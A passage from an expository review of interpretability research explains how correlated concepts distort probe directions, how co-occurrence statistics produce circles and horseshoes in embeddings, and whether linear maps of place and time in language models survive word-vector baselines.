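| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The last column leaves out the noise in the test examples. With λ = 1, the decline starts earlier, and the value in the last column is 0.86 at a training correlation of 0.8. Mueller and colleagues did not test this explanation. Small samples could produce a similar curve, because a higher correlation leaves fewer examples in which the concepts differ.

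The formula also shows that the two probes' weights in Network A are nearly orthogonal only when the noise is slight. The cosine between them is 0.04 with λ = 0.01, but 0.87 with λ = 1. As λ grows further, t approaches ρ, and the probe approaches the difference of means. A strong penalty therefore makes a probe more sensitive to correlated concepts, even though researchers often add one to make probes more reliable.

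### Balancing the data

The most direct remedy is to compute directions from data in which the concepts are uncorrelated. In Network A, using the same number of examples for each of the four combinations would make the difference of means for the first concept exactly 2u.

Balancing the dataset can waste a lot of data. With 1,000 examples and a correlation of 0.8, only 100 contain one concept without the other, so a balanced set can have at most 50 examples of each combination, or 200 in total. Balancing also becomes impractical with many concepts, since ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations and some may never occur.

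Counterfactual pairs change one concept in an otherwise identical input, but the edit may also change something else. For example, negating a statement reverses its truth, but it also adds the word "not" and changes how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark's results with numbers show that adding opposites can make a direction less effective, even when doing so seems a natural way to balance the data.

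### Fitting all the concepts at once

Joint regression keeps all the data and predicts the activations from every label together. In the two-concept case, it looks for the vectors p and q that minimise the average squared length of

h − (a·p + b·q).

The solution is p = u and q = v in all three made-up networks, whatever the angle between u and v. The method now attributes to each label only the changes in the activation that the other labels cannot explain.

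*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) applied joint regression to 256 visual concepts in photographs of objects, using vectors from an image-and-caption model and labels from a language model. Overlap, measured as the root mean square of the cosines between all pairs of directions, was 0.171 for directions based on group means and 0.111 for joint regression on the same vectors. Accounting for the labelled concepts therefore reduced the mean squared cosine by more than half. Random directions in the same 256-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.06.

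Zhou and Gerych then reduced the overlap to 0.057 by training small networks, called adapters, that transform the vectors. They measured this overlap on the transformed vectors, so it is not evidence that the original model kept the concepts separate.

Reducing the overlap between directions did not always make them more useful. Zhou and Gerych added up the directions for ten attributes of an image and checked whether the sum ranked that image in the top five of 278. Joint regression alone barely changed the success rate (57.5%, against 57.2% for group means), while adapter training raised it to 72.8%. Group means were still better at detecting individual concepts, scoring 0.907, against 0.868 for the full method, where 0.5 is chance. This is expected, because a correlated concept helps when the aim is only to predict a label.

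Like reverse R-squared, *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how well concepts account for a layer's activations. It measures how much each concept matters by dividing the layer's variance among the labelled concepts and the outcome that the model predicts, and it reports the share that none of them explains. When correlated concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns most of it to the strongest contributor.

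Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they knew the importance of every concept. Some concepts had no effect on the network but were correlated with concepts that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's estimate grew by a factor of at most 1.2. The correlation also had little effect on partial R-squared, a more standard joint method, but that method needed about 5,000 samples to reach the accuracy that ICON reached with about 250.

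They then tested a skin-cancer classifier, trained without images containing a particular microscope artifact, on datasets in which the artifact often accompanied melanoma. ICON assigned the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strong the correlation was. The importance assigned by the linear probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. The classifier had never learned to rely on the artifact, though the artifact may well be predictable from those layers.

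ICON's rule for shared variance is still an assumption. In Network A, both concepts contribute equally, so a small sampling fluctuation could determine which one ICON assigns the shared variance to. The rule works well when one concept is the source of that variance and the others are only correlated with it, as in the simulations.

### Making the directions orthogonal afterwards

Another remedy is to compute the directions as usual and then remove their overlap. Erogullari and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on the cosines between directions. With the new directions, they could add a necktie without also adding the moustache and glasses, and removing the date stamp did much less damage to clean photographs. On average, the new directions detected their concepts only slightly less well, with detection improving most for "pale skin" and declining most for "young". When the penalty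 was too strong, the directions became orthogonal but detected their concepts much less well.

The result depends on how one removes the overlap. In Network A, moving both differences of means apart by the same amount recovers u and v exactly. Keeping u + 0.8v fixed and subtracting from v + 0.8u its component along u + 0.8v gives a direction along v − 0.8u. Adding that direction would increase the second concept but reduce the first, and the fixed direction would still mix the two concepts as much as before. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used this kind of subtraction on their car probe, but note that training with more false positives as negative examples might work better.

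Orthogonalisation also assumes that the network's vectors are orthogonal. In Network B, where u and v have a cosine of 0.6, the differences of means are already correct, and rotating them equally until they are orthogonal would turn each one 18 degrees away from the correct direction. The directions for real concepts may overlap for good reason, as those for a moustache and a beard probably do, or because the concepts occurred together in the training data. Orthogonal directions produced this way are therefore not evidence that the network represents the concepts orthogonally.

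Zhou and Gerych compared orthogonalising the joint-regression directions with training an adapter, which changes the representation itself. Making the directions exactly orthogonal raised the success rate on the ten-attribute test from 57.5% to 65.7%, about half the gain from adapter training.

### Concepts that never occur apart, and concepts without labels

If two concepts always occur together, then b equals a in every example and the activation in Network A becomes

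h = a·(u + v).

The data now determine only the sum u + v. The true vectors fit perfectly, but so does any other pair with the same sum, such as u + v for the first concept and zero for the second. Collecting more examples of the same kind cannot help. The data cannot be balanced, because the examples needed to do so are missing, and the joint regression has infinitely many solutions. Orthogonalisation also fails, because the two differences of means are identical.

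Software may still return an answer, because joint regression usually includes a small penalty on large coefficients, as ConceptBasis does. In this case the penalty splits the sum equally between the two concepts, so both get the direction u + v. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the network does not distinguish the concepts. Mueller and colleagues point out that even a couple of examples in which the concepts differ make it possible in theory to separate them. Without such examples, separating them requires an assumption about the network or the data.

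An unlabelled concept causes a similar problem even when the labelled ones vary independently. Suppose the activation is a·u + b·v + c·s, where u, v and s are orthogonal unit vectors and a, b and c each have variance 1. The labels a and b are independent, while c is unlabelled and has a correlation of 0.5 with a and none with b. Joint regression on a and b then returns u + 0.5s as the direction for a. Balancing a against b doesn't remove the 0.5s term, because they are already independent. Orthogonalisation doesn't remove it either, because u + 0.5s is already orthogonal to v.

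In this example, the labelled concepts leave 25% of the variance unexplained. A researcher could therefore tell from a figure such as ICON's unexplained share that something is missing, but not which concept it is. The figure would also leave out the part of c that the regression has already attributed to a. Zhou and Gerych acknowledge the same limit for their method, which controls only for the 256 concepts on its list.

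## How does co-occurrence in data produce lines, clusters and circles?

The previous section showed that a correlation between two concepts can tilt their directions towards each other. Correlations among a dozen words can arrange all of them in a regular shape. Language models place the months around a circle in calendar order and historical years along a curve. These shapes follow from simple arithmetic whenever neighbouring items occur together more often than distant ones, and the month circle appears in word counts before anyone trains a model. A plot of such a shape therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned how calendars work.

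### Twelve months on a circle

Most of these plots come from principal component analysis, or PCA. PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. These directions are called components, and a plot usually shows only the first two.

Suppose we represent each month by a long list recording which passages of a large text mention it. Two months have a high covariance if the same passages tend to mention both. Let the covariance depend only on the number of months k between them, going the shorter way round the year, and let it halve with each step:

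c(0) = 1, c(1) = 0.5, c(2) = 0.25, …, c(6) = 0.016

December and January are one step apart, so each row of the 12-by-12 covariance table is the row above shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. PCA looks for patterns of 12 numbers, one per month, that the table rescales without changing their shape. A wave with one cycle per year is such a pattern. If month j has the value cos(30°·j), multiplying by the table gives month i the value

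Σ c(k) cos(30°·(i + k)) = λ cos(30°·i), with λ = Σ c(k) cos(30°·k),

where both sums run over all 12 shifts k. The equation holds because a step forward and a step back have the same covariance, so their sine terms cancel. A sine wave works equally well and has the same λ, as do pairs of faster waves. Each λ gives the variance along its component. The table leaves out the part that all months share, which PCA removes when it subtracts their average.

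| Cycles per year | Variance of each component (λ) | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.42 or less | 21% |

The first two components are therefore the cosine and sine with one cycle per year. Month j is at a point proportional to (cos(30°·j), sin(30°·j)), so the months form a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart.

The circle PCA finds is good evidence about the correlations, because different correlations would give a different result. If every pair of months had the same covariance, all the components would have equal variance and no plane would stand out. If the covariance fell for three months and then rose again, so that January covaried with July as much as with itself, the wave with two cycles would have the most variance, and January and July would fall on the same point.

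The circle also depends on the inner product. Whitening the 12 months gives all 11 components the same variance. As we saw earlier, whitening such a small set of words puts every pair at the same angle, so an analyst would find no circle.

### A line that bends into an arch

A sequence with a first and last item produces an arch instead. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, applied multidimensional scaling to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. This method, a relative of PCA, places points so that the distances between them match a given table. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

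To explain this, they imagined members on a line from left to right, with each bill dividing the line at a random point. Suppose there are three members at 0, 0.5 and 1, and 100 bills with evenly spread dividing points. The first two members disagree on 50 bills, and the last two disagree on the other 50. If we treat each member's votes as a vector, the steps from the first member to the second and from the second to the third change different coordinates. The two steps are therefore at right angles, and the left–right scale becomes a path that turns at every member. The outer members are √100 = 10 units apart, whereas two steps of √50 in a straight line would put them 14.1 apart.

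Diaconis and colleagues worked out the shape for evenly spaced members whose similarity falls exponentially with distance. For a member at position x between 0 and 1, the two leading coordinates are approximately

√0.07 · sin(3.67(x − 0.5)) and √0.02 · cos(6.39(x − 0.5)).

| Position on the line | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
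| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.26 | −0.14 |

This model has only one political dimension, but the second coordinate separates the middle from both ends, so an analyst might name it "moderation" and treat it as a second dimension. The same method would have produced a straight line if it had been given the exact distances along that one dimension.

A curved plot can also hide a nearly linear relationship between position and a single coordinate. In this example, a linear regression of position on the first coordinate alone has an R-squared of 0.97.

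The same arch, or horseshoe, appears for a broad class of similarity tables, because the first component rises steadily along the order and the second rises once and then falls. Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists have seen it in their data, and ecologists have standard methods for removing it.

In the voting data, correlations also produce clusters. Members of one party vote alike, so the strongest component separates the two parties. It has about 17 times the variance of the next component, which orders members within a party.

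### A circle in the word counts

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, looked for these effects in real text and in a small network trained on it. They divided a collection of Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each record into m numbers and rebuild it. The network has one vector w for each word, and its estimate of whether word i is present is

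ReLU(|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ),

where x is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, the sum covers all the other words, and bᵢ is a constant. With fewer dimensions than words, the vectors cannot all be orthogonal, so the sum is rarely zero. Earlier work on superposition mostly treated it as noise for the ReLU to filter out. Prieto and colleagues showed that it helps when words are correlated. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, for example, so the network can use one word as evidence for the other. In 81% of the held-out blocks that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the network's estimate for "Beatles".

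PCA of the columns for the 12 months in the raw records gave a circle, with no network involved. The vectors that an autoencoder with m = 1,000 learned for the months also formed a circle. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months those words occur with.

The shapes depended on the network's number of dimensions, m. With m = 200, words formed clear clusters by topic, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights. Their explanation is that this penalty favours sharing directions among correlated words, because giving each of the 10,000 words a separate direction of length 1 requires a total squared length of about 10,000, while the best linear compression needs only m.

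As m grew further, the months became nearly orthogonal and their circle disappeared, while the rarer Roman numerals stayed in order. In a made-up dataset with only 12 features in a cycle, the network produced a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, pairs of opposite vectors when it had six to ten, and 12 orthogonal vectors when it had 12. The data had the same cyclic correlations throughout, so the absence of a circle does not mean that a network no longer represents the months.

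Clear topic clusters are also weak evidence that the network represents every word in them well. Words that the autoencoder reconstructed with an R-squared below 0.3 still landed in the right clusters, because the network placed them using the words around them.

A circle of weekdays is a common counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. In these experiments, the inputs were separate yes-or-no features, one per word, and compression alone arranged them in a circle. Prieto and colleagues conclude that such circles need not contradict the idea that each feature has a single direction.

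### Months that never meet

An autoencoder trained to copy word records may tell us little about a language model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, connect the two with a theory of word vectors. For words i and j, they compare the probability of finding both close together, Pᵢⱼ, with the probability expected by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

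Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

The result is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts and 1 for a pair that occurs together three times as often as that. Models such as word2vec approximately learn the strongest components of this table.

Their central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the association between two months, years or places depends only on the distance between them. For months, this gives a circulant table and hence a circle. If associations fall exponentially with distance, a wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

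1/√(1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ measures how far the associations reach. Slow waves therefore dominate, and faster ones add ripples. In three dimensions, the months form a saddle, because the third component goes through two cycles a year. Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve like the horseshoe. For US states, the theory predicts components that vary slowly across the map.

Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Most exceptions had identifiable causes. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. "May" was out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers excluded it when computing the components. In Gemma, they omitted the leading component for states, which mainly reflected whether the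 model splits a state's name into two pieces. The agreement is therefore good for the shapes of the main components, but the activations also contain other structure, which is sometimes stronger.

In the most informative test, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence that months are related by setting every association between two months in the table to chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table rather than the sentences. They then computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the original associations.

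The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with winter months and "beach" with summer ones, so January and February can get similar vectors without ever appearing together. The edit changed only 144 of the 625 million entries in the table, which covered a vocabulary of 25,000 words. With only 1,000 dimensions, the vectors keep the strongest patterns in the table, and the seasons affect too many words for such a small edit to matter. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle in a much smaller table, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not put the months in order.

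This shows that co-occurrence can cause the circle in word vectors, and that words across the vocabulary contribute to it. The evidence for Gemma is only that its circle has a similar shape, since nobody retrained the model on altered text. Still, anyone who claims that a language model's month circle reflects more than word statistics should compare it with the circle in simple word vectors. An untrained network or shuffled month names would be too weak a baseline, because neither contains the seasonal correlations.

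### Does the model use the circle?

The geometry in these results could be a by-product of data statistics, or it could be real structure that the model learned and may use. On the first reading, circles should appear even in models that cannot reason about the calendar, and moving an activation around the circle need not change the model's answers in an orderly way. On the second, moving the activation should produce orderly changes in the answers. Both readings could be true, because a model could acquire a circle from its data and then use it.

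Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found representations of days and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Correct weekdays, out of 49 | Correct months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
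| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing among the days or months | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle does not imply an ability to use it for arithmetic.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the name of the day or month. They found a plane in which the days lay on a circle, moved the activation to another day's point in that plane, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The answer depended on the point's angle, even when they moved the point off the circle.

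The plane therefore carries the information about which day it is, and later layers use that information, so the circle is more than a feature of the plot. This does not show that the model adds two days by rotating the activation two steps, because it could instead tell the days apart by their seven positions and look up the answer.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the rotation idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses a different method. To work out six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It combines the two inputs in layer 18, at the last word of the question. A probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that word until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

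The researchers confirmed this by copying part of the activation from one kind of question into another. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, and it never named a month. When they copied from 6 + 8 into a month question instead, the model answered "February". The same 28 neurons did most of the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

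These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12. Changing the position on these circles changed the model's answers about months. The visible month circle was therefore a poor guide to the calculation, which relied on other circles. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that involve adding, so other models or tasks may differ. Their result is also compatible with that of Engels and colleagues, who intervened at the name of the month. The month circle may encode that the month is August before later layers convert August to 8.

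The points between days on the weekday circle may not represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

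They then moved the activation for a weekday up to halfway towards that of a neighbouring day and asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift outside the plane of the circle, based on the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation all the way round the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

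Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They do not call the circle spurious, and they note that continuous concepts, such as colour, may behave differently. Their conclusion fits the statistical account well, since co-occurrence determines the relative positions of the seven names but does not require anything to lie between them.

Circles and maps can also arise without such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one small network to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock, and another to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities were correlated. The first network still learned circles, and the second learned a map from which a linear probe could recover the positions of held-out cities.

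| Network | Normal accuracy | Only the circles or map kept | Only the circles or map removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| Directions between cities | 98% | 93% | 22% |

In these networks, the task is the only available explanation for the shape, and removing the shape destroys the network's ability to do the task. A large language model learns from text in which months and places are correlated and also has to answer questions about them, so its geometry could come from the correlations or from the task. A plot of the activations cannot distinguish these origins, and an intervention on the activations can show only whether the model uses the shape. To find the origin, researchers would have to change the co-occurrences that the model learns from, as Karkada and colleagues did for word vectors by editing the table of associations.

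## Do linear maps of place and time hold within countries and centuries?

The best-known map found inside a language model comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, tens of thousands of names of places, people and works, as well as news headlines. They recorded the activation at the end of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The probe's weights are

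W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where each row of A is an activation, each row of Y contains the true coordinates or date, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

| Names and what the probe predicts | Number | R-squared on new names | Proximity error | Proximity error with a whole group held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places, coordinates | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 (country) |
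| US places, coordinates | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 (state) |
| New York City places, coordinates | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 (century) |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 (decade) |
| News headlines, date | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 (year) |

Proximity error is the share of other names whose predictions land closer to a name's true point than its own prediction does, so chance is 0.5. Nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones. Probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on it. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have learned linear representations of space and time.

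They also raised the main objection, which is that the activations might contain only a separate direction for each country. A probe could multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every French place at the centre of France. The plot would look like a world map, but the geography would come from the labels used to train the probe.

This is why Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries. The held-out places usually landed in the right direction from the middle of the map, but not at the right distance. They call this result weak evidence for a map, because the model could also have features for regions that cross borders. If Portugal were held out, for example, its towns might land near Spain because Portuguese and Spanish towns appear in similar texts.

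### A score of 0.96 with no order inside the groups

A pooled R-squared can be high even when a probe orders nothing within a group. Take two equally large groups of items, one centred at −10 and the other at +10, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each. The total variance is 10² + 2² = 104. A predictor that knows only the group guesses −10 or +10, and its squared error averages 4, so

R² = 1 − 4/104 = 0.96.

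A predictor that gives every member of a group the same value scores 0.96. A second predictor, which estimates each item's true value with a typical error of 2, also scores 0.96, but its estimates correlate at 0.71 with the true values within each group. A third, which orders the items within each group perfectly but does not distinguish between groups, scores only 0.04.

Differences between groups account for even more of the variance in the real data. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude lies between countries, while 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries. A predictor given only the correct country therefore gets an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and one given only the correct century gets 1.00 after rounding. All three scores are higher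 than any in the table above.

### What fixed word vectors recover

Barenholtz tested how much of the map requires a language model by using static word vectors, such as those from word2vec and GloVe, which give each word the same vector in every context. For each of the world places and historical figures, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in the name, then trained linear probes on these averages. R-squared was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. As with the circle of months, static vectors are a more demanding baseline than an untrained network.

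Some of the words behind the result are easy to interpret. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". Similarity to a single word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with the coordinates, although none of these words is explicitly about location.

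Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) gave an earlier warning in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, where they predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities from word2vec and several early language models. Linear probes reduced the error relative to shuffled coordinates by 50% for word2vec and by 36–56% for the language models. The predictions were usually on about the right continent but thousands of kilometres off.

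Newer models do much better than static vectors. Barenholtz reproduced the published scores for Llama-2-7B and added Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model.

| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R² for year of death | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
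| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Correct country or century only | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | 1.00 | none |

Most of the models' lead over static vectors arises as they process the name. Averaging the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to the pieces of a name before any processing gave scores of 0.53 and 0.60 for coordinates and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as static vectors. The lead does not come from the models' longer vectors, because the scores fell only to 0.86, 0.87 and 0.76 when Barenholtz reduced Llama-2's activations to 300 principal components, the length of the static vectors.

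Part of that processing may be working out which place or person a name refers to. To test this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each Wikipedia entry as well as for each word. The table covers the held-out names that have such a vector.

| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
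| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R-squared, the entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 on year of death. But the match with Pythia depends on the metric, because Pythia's typical error is half that of the entity vectors. R-squared uses squared errors, so a few badly misplaced names can offset much better precision on the rest.

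The entity vectors also have two advantages over the language models. Each vector is already matched to the correct entity, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of much of the data. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough to produce such scores, rather than as a fair comparison with the models.

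### Order within a country or a century

Barenholtz concludes from the low correlations within groups that the models' advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. The evidence for this is stronger for places than for people.

Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, while Llama-2's median error is 95 years. Even a probe that read a true timeline would order people badly within a century if its errors were that large. Suppose the errors are equally large everywhere and unrelated to the true date, and a share g of the variance lies inside groups. For a least-squares probe, the expected correlation r within groups then follows from the pooled score:

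r² = gR² / (gR² + 1 − R²)

For year of death, g is 0.004. With Llama-2's R-squared of 0.78, r is 0.12, which is exactly the measured value.

| Representation | Within centuries, measured / expected | Latitude within countries, measured / expected |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.48 |

A blurred timeline would therefore produce the same death-year results, so they are not evidence that the probe sorts people into centuries. GloVe also fits the formula, so word associations alone can produce such a timeline. Within countries, however, all three representations order places worse than an evenly blurred map would, which supports Barenholtz's reading for places.

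These correlations also describe only one probe, and ordering places correctly within countries would barely have improved its fit because only 3–4% of the variance lies there. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a country label could linearly predict, R-squared fell to 0.01 or less. But a new probe trained on the remainder had correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 with latitude and longitude within countries, well above the original 0.35 and 0.23, so the first probe had missed some of the order within countries.

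Static word vectors account for only part of this order. Removing what the averaged word vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Within centuries, the correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03, so word vectors could account for most of the little order the probe found there.

Probes trained on a narrower range also find finer structure. On US places alone, Gurnee and Tegmark reached an R-squared of 0.80 with Llama-2-7B. On songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, they reached 0.79, so the activations distinguish dates within a single lifetime. The same objection applies at this scale, because a probe could place US towns only by state and songs only by decade. One of the headlines mentions "socially distanced" pilgrims, which almost any method could date to the pandemic. Barenholtz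 did not run the word-vector baseline on these datasets, so it is still unknown how much of this finer structure requires a language model.

Models' answers also become less accurate at finer scales. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand coordinates, models were right about the country in 79–82% of cases, the province in 46–52% and the city in 6–9%. Some decline is inevitable because there are many more cities than countries to choose from.

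### Leaving out a continent or a period

A random split tests a probe on new places in countries already in its training data. Barenholtz instead held out each of five continents in turn. For Llama-2, R-squared over the held-out predictions was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average. For GloVe, the values were −0.52 and −0.89. With Oceania held out, the median error in longitude was between 148 and 181 degrees. Errors that large put Australian towns near the longitude of Britain or farther west, perhaps because the probe relied on associations that English-speaking countries share.

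Predicting locations in the Americas with a probe trained on the other continents is a harsh test, because the probe must extrapolate to longitudes it has hardly seen. A model that stored longitude as a circle might also fail, even though its map would be better than a flat one.

The results for time are clearer because some of the held-out periods lie between others. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods. Llama-2's median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, close to the 101 years under a random split, but 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. The probe therefore works for periods between those it was trained on, but not for periods outside them. Across all five periods, R-squared was 0.19 for Llama-2, −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. The entity vectors had nearly matched Llama-2 under a random split, so that split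 may have hidden a real difference, although the entity vectors cover only 63% of the figures.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found the same limit without training a probe. They subtracted the embeddings of early texts from those of late ones and ranked other texts along the resulting direction. With daily news from 2020 to 2025, this method ordered days between the reference dates well but did not reliably order days outside them. They conclude that the direction follows changes in what the news was about rather than a universal time axis. The method also ordered days better over longer windows, as expected if a fixed amount of noise matters less when the dates are farther apart.

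### What the word-vector baseline refutes

A high R-squared on a random split of names is not enough to show that a model has a map or a timeline. Fixed word associations can produce much of that score, and knowing only the country or century each name belongs to would produce an even higher one.

This does not show that language models lack maps, and Barenholtz does not claim that it does. The largest model in the comparison had 7 billion parameters, while Gurnee and Tegmark got their best results with 70 billion. Llama-2-7B is still clearly more precise than every static baseline and clearly better at ordering places within countries. Word statistics also record which places are near one another, so a model that has learned this from text has learned something true about the world.

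The baseline also does not weaken the evidence from interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated with release dates at 0.77. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and held the neuron at different values. This changed the model's predicted decade in all three cases. The decades are all in the same century, so a century label could not explain the change.

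Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the activations for city names in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The models predicted a city's country more accurately when the changes moved a probe's reading toward the city's true coordinates, and less accurately when they moved it in the opposite direction. This is evidence that the models use geographic information, but because they only had to name the country, it doesn't show whether that information is a map or a set of country labels.

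### Directions for pain and emotion

The same baseline applies to claims about what models represent internally. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for pain in 25 open models. The controls included frightening and unpleasant sentences. On held-out everyday sentences, the direction's AUC, the probability that a pain sentence scores higher than a control, was 0.91–1.00. Barenholtz got 0.85–0.88 on the same sentences with averaged word vectors, while simple keyword methods reached at most 0.73.

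Part of the original case for a direction specific to pain was its low cosine similarity with the fear direction. Tagliabue and colleagues later showed that this similarity depends on what one subtracts, and Barenholtz found the same pattern in GloVe.

| How the directions are built | Cosine of pain with fear, language models | The same in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Pain minus all controls, fear minus neutral sentences | 0.12 | 0.05 |
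| Both minus neutral sentences | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Both minus all controls | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The controls include frightening sentences, so subtracting them from the pain sentences pushes the pain direction away from fear. A low cosine between pain and fear obtained this way is weak evidence of how a model distinguishes them.

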